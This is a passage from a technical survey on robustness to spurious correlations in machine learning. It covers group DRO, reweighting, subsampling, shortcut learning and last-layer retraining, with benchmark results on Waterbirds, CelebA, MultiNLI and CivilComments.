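The constants $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. Even at $\lambda = 0$, where the network fits its training data perfectly, it behaves like a linear model with a positive ridge penalty and therefore relies on the spurious part. In simulations at $\lambda = 0$ with $d = 400$ and $n = 2{,}000$, the common tanh activation gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious part, while a nearly linear activation gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance. Because the formula divides $\lambda$ by $p$, mild weight decay makes little difference in a very wide network. Weight decay can only increase the effective penalty, so no choice of $\lambda$ brings it to zero.

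### When a network learns the shortcut first

Early stopping is most harmful when a network learns the spurious feature well before the core one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that this order of learning occurs in a task where the core feature is harder to compute. The inputs are strings of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, so it is positive exactly when the first two values differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone gives any information about the label. The spurious feature, or shortcut, is the third value, $x_3$, which equals the label except in a minority of examples, a fraction $\rho$ of the total.

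They train both layers of a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent, with fresh examples at every step. At first the spurious and core features both grow exponentially, but the spurious feature $x_3$ has a far larger head start because it correlates with the label directly. After on the order of $(\log\log d)/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the network's predictions follow $x_3$ on almost every input. Stopping here gives close to 100% accuracy on the majority and close to 0% on the minority.

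If the minority share $\rho$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, the shortcut goes on to suppress the core feature, and minority accuracy tends to zero as $d$ grows, even after enough steps to learn XOR without a shortcut. For constant $\rho$, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified calculation instead of a full proof. In these, the network's growing losses on the minority eventually halt and then reverse the shortcut's growth. In simulations with 100 dimensions, some neurons began to pick up the XOR rule around step 500, and for large enough $\rho$ the network came to classify both groups perfectly, although other neurons kept the shortcut.

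Their simplified calculation follows a single neuron and gives the time at which the core feature overtakes the shortcut, counted from when the shortcut has stopped growing:

$$\frac{\log\big(\sqrt{g}/w_0\big)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,g}, \qquad g = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

Here $w_0$ is the initial size of the core feature, and one unit of time is one step divided by the learning rate. A learner has to train longer before it can safely stop when counterexamples are rarer. With $w_0 = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives about 250 steps for a minority of 10%, about 1,200 for 1% and about 8,100 for 0.1%.

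Since every step uses new examples, the network never memorises any of them, so interpolation does not cause its failure. Early stopping therefore guards against one cause of poor robustness, memorised noise, while exposing the learner to another. Just Train Twice, a method for improving accuracy on minorities, makes use of this by training a first model briefly, treating its errors as likely minority examples, and giving them more weight in a second round of training. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the method would work poorly if the first model were stopped too soon, because its errors would not yet coincide with the minority.

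### Group DRO with strong weight decay

The main experimental evidence for regularisation comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who combined it with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever training group has the highest loss. It keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss. This adds less than 5% to the running time. It requires a group label for every training example, but not for test examples.

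They compared group DRO with ordinary training (ERM) on Waterbirds and CelebA, using a ResNet-50. For strong weight decay, they used a coefficient of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, which are 10,000 and 1,000 times the usual 0.0001. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
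| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted essentially all the training data. Once every group's loss is close to zero, no group is clearly the worst, so group DRO has nothing left to correct. On CelebA it matched ordinary training exactly. Sagawa and colleagues describe the unregularised results as similar overall, but group DRO was 17 points better on Waterbirds, so it still helped there despite the near-perfect fit.

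Regularisation lowered the worst group's accuracy under ordinary training in every case. A network that cannot fit all its training data must make some errors, and errors on the 56 waterbirds on land have little effect on an average over 4,795 images. With strong weight decay, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of its worst Waterbirds training group correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. With early stopping, ordinary training classified only 7.1% correctly, as expected of a network that learns the background first. Its average test accuracy was still 93.8%, so the average alone would not have revealed the failure.

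Regularisation shrank the difference between training and test accuracy within each group. This helps group DRO, which achieves high accuracy on every training group, because more of that accuracy carries over to new images. Group DRO's average accuracy was at most three percentage points lower than that of ordinary training under the same regularisation.

Ordinary training gets a fairer test when its regularisation is tuned for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues did this by searching over weight-decay strengths and stopping times, using the worst group's validation accuracy. They also included upweighting, which samples every group equally often, and a third dataset, MultiNLI. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions.

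| Worst-group test accuracy | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Even the best settings improved ordinary training by only four to seven points over its standard version on the image datasets. The large gains came from taking the groups into account. On MultiNLI, with the language model BERT, stronger weight decay did not help, and group DRO's improvement came from early stopping. Upweighting did worse there than ordinary training.

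The group DRO results in this comparison also include an adjustment for group size. Accuracy drops more between training and test for small groups. Under strong weight decay, it dropped by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, which makes the method fit small groups more closely. With strong weight decay, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. If $C$ is too large, the method does worse on the large groups.

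### Group DRO in the Gaussian model

The same calculation as for the first gradient step shows when this combination can succeed. Treat each environment as a group, and let $\bar{w}_1$ and $\bar{w}_2$ be the averages of $yx$ in the two environments. With very strong weight decay, group DRO returns a multiple of the shortest vector on the line segment between $\bar{w}_1$ and $\bar{w}_2$.

Without noise, the segment runs from $\mu_c + \theta_1\mu_s$ to $\mu_c + \theta_2\mu_s$. If $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2$ is zero or negative, the shortest vector on the segment is $\mu_c$, and the classifier is invariant. The groups in Waterbirds resemble the case where $\theta_2$ is negative, because the background in the two small groups is typical of the other label.

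Noise changes the answer, because the length of a vector on the segment then includes memorised noise. The noise adds least to the length when each environment is weighted in proportion to its size, as in the pooled average. With environments of 800 and 100 examples, $\theta_2 = 0$ and $r_s = 2r_c$, group DRO gets its robust error below 1/2 only if a typical noise vector is less than about six times as long as the spurious signal. In the theorem's worked case it is 240 times as long, and group DRO returns the maximum-margin classifier however strong the weight decay is. That classifier's spurious component is 71 times its core component. The success on photographs therefore probably depends on image features whose signals are strong compared with what a network can memorise about each image.

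Group DRO fails when $\theta_2$ is positive, even without noise. At $\theta_2 = 1/2$ the shortest vector is $\mu_c + \tfrac12\mu_s$, and with $r_s = 2r_c$ its spurious component is still twice its core component. Group DRO can only mix the environments with non-negative weights, so it cannot reduce reliance on the spurious feature below the level in the better of the two environments. Algorithm 1 removes the spurious direction by giving environment 1 a negative weight.

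## Subsampling the larger groups

Subsampling is another way to balance the groups. It keeps every example in the smallest group, draws the same number at random from each larger group, then trains as usual. It doesn't limit how closely the classifier fits the remaining examples. In 2020 Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling works on large models that fit all their training data, where giving small groups more weight fails.

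### Reweighting stops helping as models grow

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by $1/\hat p_g$, where $\hat p_g$ is the share of training examples in its group $g$, so every group counts equally. The first section gave the CelebA results for networks of different widths. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds, using a linear classifier on up to 10,000 random features, and on synthetic data.

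| Data | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% |

The best Waterbirds model had only 90 features and misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group. Average test error, by contrast, was lowest for the largest models.

Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. So increasing model size removes the benefit of reweighting but does little further harm to models trained without it. This is consistent with *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), which reports that under ordinary training, increasing model size generally does not hurt worst-group performance, and often improves it when the models are pretrained.

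### Majority share and the strength of the spurious feature

Sagawa and colleagues used the synthetic data to vary one property at a time. Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, each either +1 or −1. The two agree in a "majority" fraction $p_{\text{maj}}$ of the 3,000 training examples, normally 90%. The input has 100 core coordinates centred on $y$ with variance $\sigma_c^2 = 100$, and 100 spurious coordinates centred on $a$ with variance $\sigma_s^2 = 1$. The ratio $\sigma_c^2/\sigma_s^2$ measures how much more clearly the input shows the attribute than the label.

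Large models did worse on the minority only when both the majority fraction and this ratio were high enough. When the groups were the same size, large models beat all the small ones. Small models did better only when the ratio was about 1 or more. When the spurious coordinates carried no signal, a large model again had the lowest worst-group error.

These results suggested an explanation based on memorisation. A model that predicts from the spurious feature gets the majority right and has to memorise only the minority. A model that predicts from a noisy core feature has to memorise the examples in both groups where that feature is misleading. If training favours the solution with less to memorise, it will favour the spurious feature when the minority is small.

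### The cost of memorising in a linear model

Sagawa and colleagues made this precise with one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

$$x_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_c^2), \qquad x_s \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_s^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \frac{\sigma_n^2}{N}I\right).$$

For large $N$, the noise vectors all have length about $\sigma_n$ and are nearly orthogonal, so a classifier can memorise each example separately, as in the Gaussian model. Raising an example's score $y\,(w\cdot x)$ by $\alpha$ this way adds $\alpha^2/\sigma_n^2$ to the squared length of $w$. The maximum-margin classifier points in the same direction as the shortest $w$ that gives every training example a score of at least 1, so it keeps the total squared length added by memorising as small as possible.

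A separator that ignores the core feature can fit the majority examples with a fixed weight on the spurious feature and memorise the rest. Its squared length is at most a constant plus a constant times $n_{\min}/\sigma_n^2$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. A separator that ignores the spurious feature has to memorise a fixed share of all $n$ examples, because noise in the core feature leaves them below the required score. Its squared length is therefore at least a constant times $n/\sigma_n^2$. When $n_{\min}$ is small enough relative to $n$, the separator that uses the spurious feature is shorter.

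The theorem extends this comparison to separators that use both features. It assumes a majority share of at least 99.95%, at least 100 minority examples, a core variance of at least 1, a nearly noiseless spurious feature, and $\sigma_n^2 \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$, which means that memorising examples requires a large weight norm. Under these assumptions, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability when $N$ is large enough. Without the noise features, the reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4 in one such setting, given unlimited data.

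Those conditions require at least 200,000 majority examples, but the effect does not. The next table gives the maximum-margin classifier when $\sigma_c = 1$, the spurious feature is noiseless, the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal, and $n$ is large compared with $\sigma_n^2$. (The figures follow from the model, and Sagawa and colleagues do not report them.)

| Majority share | Spurious weight divided by core weight | Majority error | Minority error |
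|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 4.3% | 39% |
| 90% | 1.21 | 1.4% | 58% |
| 95% | 1.80 | 0.3% | 79% |

Every classifier in the table fits its training data perfectly. At a majority share of 90%, the minority error is already worse than chance. It falls to 15.9% when the groups are equal in size, which is the error of a classifier that uses only the core feature.

Evidence on real networks is less direct. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that interfering with a network's critical neurons substantially lowers accuracy on minority groups but barely changes it on majority groups. We would expect this if the network stores minority examples separately.

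### Why weights in the loss wash out

A correctly classified example with a high score $s$ has a logistic loss of about $e^{-s}$. Multiplying this loss by $k$ gives $e^{-(s - \ln k)}$, which has the same effect as lowering the score by $\ln k$. In CelebA, reweighting gives a blond man about 52 times the weight of a non-blond woman, and $\ln 52$ is about 4. This shift matters while scores are small, but on separable data the scores grow without limit during training, and a shift of 4 becomes negligible beside scores in the hundreds. The classifier's direction converges to the maximum-margin direction whatever the weights are. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends this kind of analysis to wide neural networks, which it approximates by linearised ones.

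This explains why reweighting and group DRO in the previous section needed strong weight decay or early stopping, which both keep the scores small. Strong weight decay also helped the large reweighted models of Sagawa and colleagues, although a small model still did best on CelebA.

Reweighting the smaller environment works perfectly in the earlier example with $\theta_2 = -1$, but the weights there were the coefficients $\beta_i$ of the examples inside the classifier, which the learner set directly. Weights in the loss influence those coefficients only during training, and their influence fades as training continues.

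### What happens when the majority shrinks

Removing an example removes its margin constraint, so subsampling can change the maximum-margin classifier, whereas reweighting cannot. In the memorisation argument, this means that a separator based on the core feature no longer has to memorise thousands of majority examples.

A balanced CelebA training set contains 5,548 of the 162,770 images, and a balanced Waterbirds set only 224 of 4,795. On these sets and on balanced synthetic data, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had lower error on average and on the worst group. An overparameterised network trained on the balanced CelebA set had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, and its average error of 11.1% was also slightly lower. The results hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. But balancing raised the average error, which was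 4.6% with ordinary training on all the images.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains the benefit of subsampling by the tails of the data rather than by memorisation. The maximum-margin classifier depends only on the outermost points of each class, and a larger sample reaches further into the tails of its distribution. The largest of 3,498 standard Gaussian draws is typically about 3.5, and the largest of 56 about 2.2. If this difference in reach exceeds the distance between the centres of the large and small groups with the same label, the small group's points lie behind those of the large group and no longer constrain the boundary. The classifier then converges to one that uses the spurious feature. Uniformly distributed data have no tails, so both samples reach the same edge, and the full data already lead to the invariant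 classifier.

To test this in low dimensions, Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced the features of a trained ResNet-50 to their four leading principal components and fitted a linear classifier. Balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. A linear classifier with four inputs has almost no capacity to memorise thousands of images, so memorisation by the classifier cannot explain the gain. However, the network that produced the features could have memorised its unbalanced training data.

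The benefit also depends on how much the groups' rules differ. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analyse regression on random features, with a different linear rule for each group. With 80% of the data in the majority, subsampling helps the minority most when the two rules point in very different directions. When the rules are similar and the model is large, subsampling does slightly worse than using all the data. Larger models never hurt the minority in this setting, but they did in a classification version that was only simulated, when the angle between the rules was obtuse.

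### Balanced samples and the impossibility theorem

A subsampled classifier can fit its data with a large margin and still be robust. This does not contradict the theorem of Wald and colleagues, because the theorem does not cover the values of $\theta$ involved. In the synthetic data above, majority examples behave like an environment with $\theta = 1$ and minority examples like one with $\theta = -1$. For equal sample sizes and the largest permitted margin, the theorem requires $\theta_2 > -1/96$.

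Take the worked case from the earlier sections, with very short signals, and cut environment 1 from 800 examples to 100. The maximum-margin classifier is then very close to the average of $yx$ over the 200 examples that remain. Apart from noise, this average is

$$\mu_c + \frac{1 + \theta_2}{2}\,\mu_s.$$

The table compares it with the average over all 900 examples. The last column uses the squared signal ratio from the worked case, $r_s^2/r_c^2 = 80$. A value of 1 or more in that column means a robust error of at least 1/2.

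| $\theta_2$ | Share of $\mu_s$ left, all data | Share of $\mu_s$ left, subsampled | Spurious component divided by core component, subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| −1/2 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 1/2 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 60 |

At $\theta_2 = -1$ the spurious direction cancels. The classifier separates the 200 retained examples with a margin of about 0.07, and its robust error is practically zero. It also classifies the 700 discarded examples correctly, but it treats them as it would new data, and its margin on them is only about 0.000003.

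At $\theta_2 = 0$, half of the spurious signal remains, so balancing the environments helps only if $r_s^2 < 2r_c^2$. In the simulation by Wald and colleagues, $r_s^2 = 4r_c^2$, so the classifier still fails. Their theorem also applies to balanced data. At $\theta_2 = 0$, with the proof's constants, it rules out every learner that keeps the margin if $r_s^2 \geq 213r_c^2$.

Equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals are therefore not enough. The groups have to contain opposed correlations, such as healthy patients with the misleading mark and sick patients without it, and someone has to record whether each training image has the mark. Algorithm 1 needs only the name of the hospital for each image, and it can also handle a cue that is merely weaker at the second hospital.

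### How much the discarded data could have helped

In the Gaussian model, discarding most of a dataset by subsampling adds only a limited amount of noise. At $\theta_2 = -1$ a learner could keep all the data, average $yx$ in each environment and add the two averages with equal weights. If the minority has $m$ examples and the majority has $M$, the squared length of the noise in half that sum is $\sigma^2 d\,(1/m + 1/M)/4$. This equals $\sigma^2d/(2m)$ with subsampling, where $M = m$, and falls to $\sigma^2d/(4m)$ with an unlimited majority. Even unlimited majority data would therefore reduce the noise only as much as doubling both groups in the balanced sample.

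Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove a limit on how small any learning algorithm can make its excess risk on the hardest problem in a class. Excess risk is the amount by which the expected error exceeds that of the best possible classifier. The inputs are single numbers between 0 and 1, and the test data contain equal shares of both groups.

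In their first setting, label shift, the minority group is one of the two labels, and the density of inputs for each label changes only gradually. Every algorithm then has an excess risk of at least

$$\frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

on some problem, however many majority examples it has. To classify an input, the learner has to know which label's density is higher there. Unlimited majority data reveal one density exactly and leave the other as uncertain as before. A simple method matches the bound up to a constant: balance the classes, divide the interval into about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ bins, and predict the more common label in each bin. Halving either bound takes eight times as many minority examples.

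In the second setting, the groups have different distributions of inputs but the same relation between input and label. If $\tau$ measures how much the distributions overlap, from 0 to 1, the lower bound is

$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-\tau) + n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}.$$

When the overlap is small compared with $n_{\min}/n_{\text{maj}}$, majority examples add little, and subsampling is again optimal up to a constant. When the groups overlap heavily, the bound does not rule out that a learner using all the data could do much better than subsampling.

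Both settings differ from the two-environment model, where the relation between input and label changes with $\theta$ and both labels are equally common. "Optimal" also refers to performance on the hardest problem in a very broad class. Chatterji and colleagues point out that an algorithm that exploits more structure could beat subsampling.

They also trained convolutional networks on photographs of cats and dogs, using importance weights and early stopping. The initial training set had 2,500 cats and 500 dogs. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about six percentage points. Adding only cats produced little or no gain and sometimes a loss.

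### Balancing on four benchmarks

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared subsampling with other methods on the two image datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of an identity such as a religion. They tried 50 random settings for each method and dataset and chose among them by worst-group validation accuracy. The last column shows how far the average fell when they allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping.

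| Worst-group test accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Drop without regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 9.4 points |
| Subsampled classes | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 8.5 points |
| Reweighted groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 12.0 points |
| Subsampled groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 1.5 points |
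| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 10.3 points |

With careful tuning, the three methods that use groups have similar accuracy except on MultiNLI. Without regularisation, only group subsampling keeps its accuracy, which is consistent with the argument about loss weights. Subsampling was also about seven times faster per epoch than group DRO. Ordinary training does far better here than in the earlier group DRO comparison, probably because the search over settings was wider.

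Idrissi and colleagues implement reweighting by sampling each group equally often, and observe that stopping training early then amounts to subsampling the larger groups. For example, one epoch on CelebA includes each blond man about 29 times on average but only about 43% of the non-blond women.

On MultiNLI, group DRO leads by more than eight points. Negation words appear in only a small part of that dataset, so Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing the groups discards too much useful data to remove a mild correlation.

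Choosing settings also depends on group labels. When the researchers selected models by average validation accuracy, subsampling the groups lost 10.4 points and every other method lost more.

Balancing only the classes needs no attribute labels in training, but Idrissi and colleagues advised against doing it by subsampling. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, trace its failures to the structure of the groups. Class subsampling hurt the worst group on Waterbirds because cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, which were already a small group. It helped the worst group on CelebA because it removes only non-blond people, which raises the share of blond men in the training data from 0.9% to 2.9%.

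LaBonte and colleagues also tested alternatives to subsampling without early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, giving the smaller class more weight or sampling it more often improved worst-group accuracy at first, but after long training it did no better than no balancing at all. Removing some of the larger class and then sampling both classes equally often worked better on two of the datasets. On CivilComments, they reduced the class ratio to 3 to 1 before sampling and reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%.

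Their results on model size narrow the 2020 finding. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 to 101 million parameters, using the best form of class balancing for each dataset. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept rising as networks grew well past the size at which they fitted all their training data, even though the groups within each class were still unequal. On CivilComments, it fell slightly past that size.

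The groups don't need to be exactly balanced either. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a separate weight for each example from its estimated effect on the worst group. The weights of minority groups rose, and those of some majority groups, such as landbirds on land, fell. The best models were still trained with unequal weights, both between groups and within them.

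## Retraining the last layer on held-out data

With subsampling, a network has to learn everything from a small balanced dataset. With last-layer retraining, the network first learns its features from all the training data in the ordinary way, then uses the balanced data only to determine how much each feature counts.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the best-known version, deep feature reweighting (DFR). They argue that ordinary training usually learns the core features, but that the last layer gives too much weight to the spurious ones. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds and measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.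 The same change raised the accuracy of a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background from 38.4% to 94%.

DFR has four steps:

1. Train a network on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last.
3. Take held-out data with group labels and subsample the larger groups.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples by logistic regression, with an $\ell_1$ penalty that sets many weights to zero. Repeat this for ten random draws and average the weights.

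On the benchmarks, the held-out data come from the validation set. The table gives worst-group test accuracy and includes two variants that refit the last layer on a balanced part of the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Last layer refitted on training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
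| Same, but the network never saw the minority groups | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Last layer refitted on validation data (DFR) | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO except on MultiNLI, and it needs group labels only for the validation set. It lowers average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments.

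### Comparison with the two-stage algorithm

DFR resembles Algorithm 1 of Wald and colleagues in outline, but the second stages differ considerably.

| | Algorithm 1 | DFR with a ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | averages $yx$ in each environment | trains a network on all the training data |
| Frozen afterwards | two average vectors | all layers but the last |
| Refitted | 2 weights | 2,048 weights and an intercept |
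| Data for refitting | the other half of each environment | about 530 validation images on Waterbirds |
| Labels needed | environment, for all the data | group, for the held-out data |
| What counters the spurious feature | a constraint of equal mean scores | equal group sizes |
| Evidence | a proof in the Gaussian model | experiments |

Algorithm 1 has only two weights, so it cannot memorise its held-out examples. DFR's last layer has nearly four times as many weights as examples on Waterbirds, so without a penalty it could generally fit them all perfectly. DFR still reached 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA without the $\ell_1$ penalty, so this does less harm than the impossibility theorem might suggest. Balanced groups contain the spurious correlation in both directions, which is the case where a linear classifier can be invariant and still keep a margin.

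Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining more of the network on the same few images lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. It was 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer, 90.7% when they retrained the last block of layers, and 35.6% when they trained the whole network from scratch.

### Whether the examples have to be new

Comparing the second and third rows of the results table isolates the effect of reusing data. Both rows fit the last layer to balanced training examples, but in only one had the network already trained on the minority examples among them. Leaving those examples out of the first stage raised worst-group accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA, where the minority group is blond men. The gain was 8.5 percentage points on CivilComments and 1.5 on MultiNLI, and there was no gain on Waterbirds.

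Kirichenko and colleagues explain this by a shift in the features. A network represents its training images differently from new images of the same group, so a last layer fitted to the training images receives different features at test time. Algorithm 1 has a similar problem if it reuses its stage-1 examples, because their scores then contain memorised noise.

On CelebA, retraining on a balanced subset of only 728 validation images gave much better accuracy than retraining on a balanced subset of 5,548 training images, so the amount of data does not explain the result. Held-out examples therefore help when the data are balanced, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they would help without balancing.

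### A test of two explanations

In an earlier study, LaBonte, Muthukumar and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on held-out data improved worst-group accuracy even when those data were as unbalanced as the training set. They called this a "free lunch". LaBonte and Muthukumar later returned to the question in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025).

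Hill and colleagues first suspected a combination of two effects. In neural collapse, long training shrinks the features of each class towards a single point, the class mean. Majority groups dominate that mean, so the original last layer would be biased towards them. The features of held-out examples do not collapse in this way, so gradient descent on them might lead to a more robust maximum-margin classifier.

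They tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, using a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, with three random seeds. None of the predictions held up:

- **Collapse.** The variation within classes, relative to the variation between them, did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual training. On training and held-out data, the measure stayed within a factor of ten.
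- **Convergence.** After ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted layer still had not reached the maximum-margin direction.
- **Margin and accuracy.** The correlation between a group's smallest held-out margin and its test accuracy ranged from −0.14 to 0.53.

Their second hypothesis was that the held-out data had simply been better balanced. To test it, they varied the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out data. They kept the total amount of data in each stage fixed and the classes equal in size. For a fair comparison, they also included the held-out examples in ordinary training.

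Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out data had the better group ratio, and did worse when they had the poorer one. The two methods also responded similarly to balance. The correlation between their worst-group accuracies, averaged over group ratios, was above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. CelebA was the least consistent, with a correlation of only 0.35 at one ratio. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern on the two image datasets with a Swin Transformer, a different type of network.

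They then kept the groups in their natural proportions. On all four datasets, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ordinary training.

This removes most of the "free lunch". On Waterbirds, the earlier study had used half of the validation set, where each type of bird appears equally often on land and water, whereas the ratio in the training data is about 19 to 1. On CelebA and CivilComments, it had compared retraining with networks weakened by a poor method of class balancing. Refitting the last layer repaired that damage, so it is still a useful way to correct a badly balanced training run without repeating it.

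More balanced held-out data is usually better, but on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the held-out groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues say this is because the best mixture for MultiNLI contains more examples from the majority groups.

### Balancing without group labels

Hill and colleagues argue that some methods improve robustness by balancing the groups indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), for example, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label. It also adjusts for class size. At $\gamma = 4$, an example with $p = 0.1$ gets about 25 times the weight of one with $p = 0.9$. Because the original network does worst on minority groups, their examples gain the most weight.

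*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* uses a few group labels for the same purpose. It weights held-out examples without group labels so that the refitted layer does well on a small set with them. Because the method refits only a linear layer, with an $\ell_2$ penalty, it can calculate each weight's exact effect on the worst group's loss with little compute. Its worst-group accuracy was on average 1.0 percentage point higher than that of the best earlier method with the same number of group labels.

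### What held-out data contribute

Together, these experiments suggest that held-out data are not enough on their own. Retraining on fresh examples without better balance brought no reliable gain. Balanced examples that the network had already seen did help, but often less than balanced held-out examples.

The Gaussian model has the same structure. In its worked case, with $\theta_2 = 0$, suppose stage 2 of Algorithm 1 used fresh examples but dropped its constraint and minimised the ordinary loss. It would give the average from environment 1 a large positive weight, because that average has less noise and its spurious part does no harm on either set of held-out examples. But with a squared signal ratio of 80, a weight only 1/79 as large as environment 2's already pushes the robust error to one half. Taking equal numbers from the two environments would not prevent this. The learner needs the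 constraint as well as the fresh examples. (This calculation follows from the model and is not in the paper.)

DFR can do without a constraint because, as with group subsampling, someone has labelled the spurious attribute of the examples it balances.

### How heavily to weight a rare class

DFR balances its data by discarding examples. One could instead keep them all and give the rare ones more weight in the loss, but this fails when the model separates its training data. A retrained last layer often doesn't separate its data, since it may have fewer dimensions $d$ than there are held-out examples $n$. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) works out the right weight for this case. Its analysis covers rare classes but not spurious features.

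In their model, a fraction $\pi_+$ of the examples belongs to the rare class and $\pi_- = 1 - \pi_+$ to the common one. The inputs form two Gaussian clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with variance 1 in every direction. The learner minimises the squared difference between each example's score $y\,(w\cdot x + b)$ and 1, with weight $\rho$ on the rare class. As $d$ and $n$ grow at a fixed ratio $d/n$, the two classes have equal error when

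$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{d/n}{2\pi_+ - d/n} = \frac{2\pi_- - d/n}{2\pi_+ - d/n}.$$

The usual choice is $\pi_-/\pi_+$, which makes the classes count equally. For a rare class with a share of 0.2, this ratio is 4, but the formula gives $(1.6 - 0.2)/(0.4 - 0.2) = 7$ at $d/n = 0.2$.

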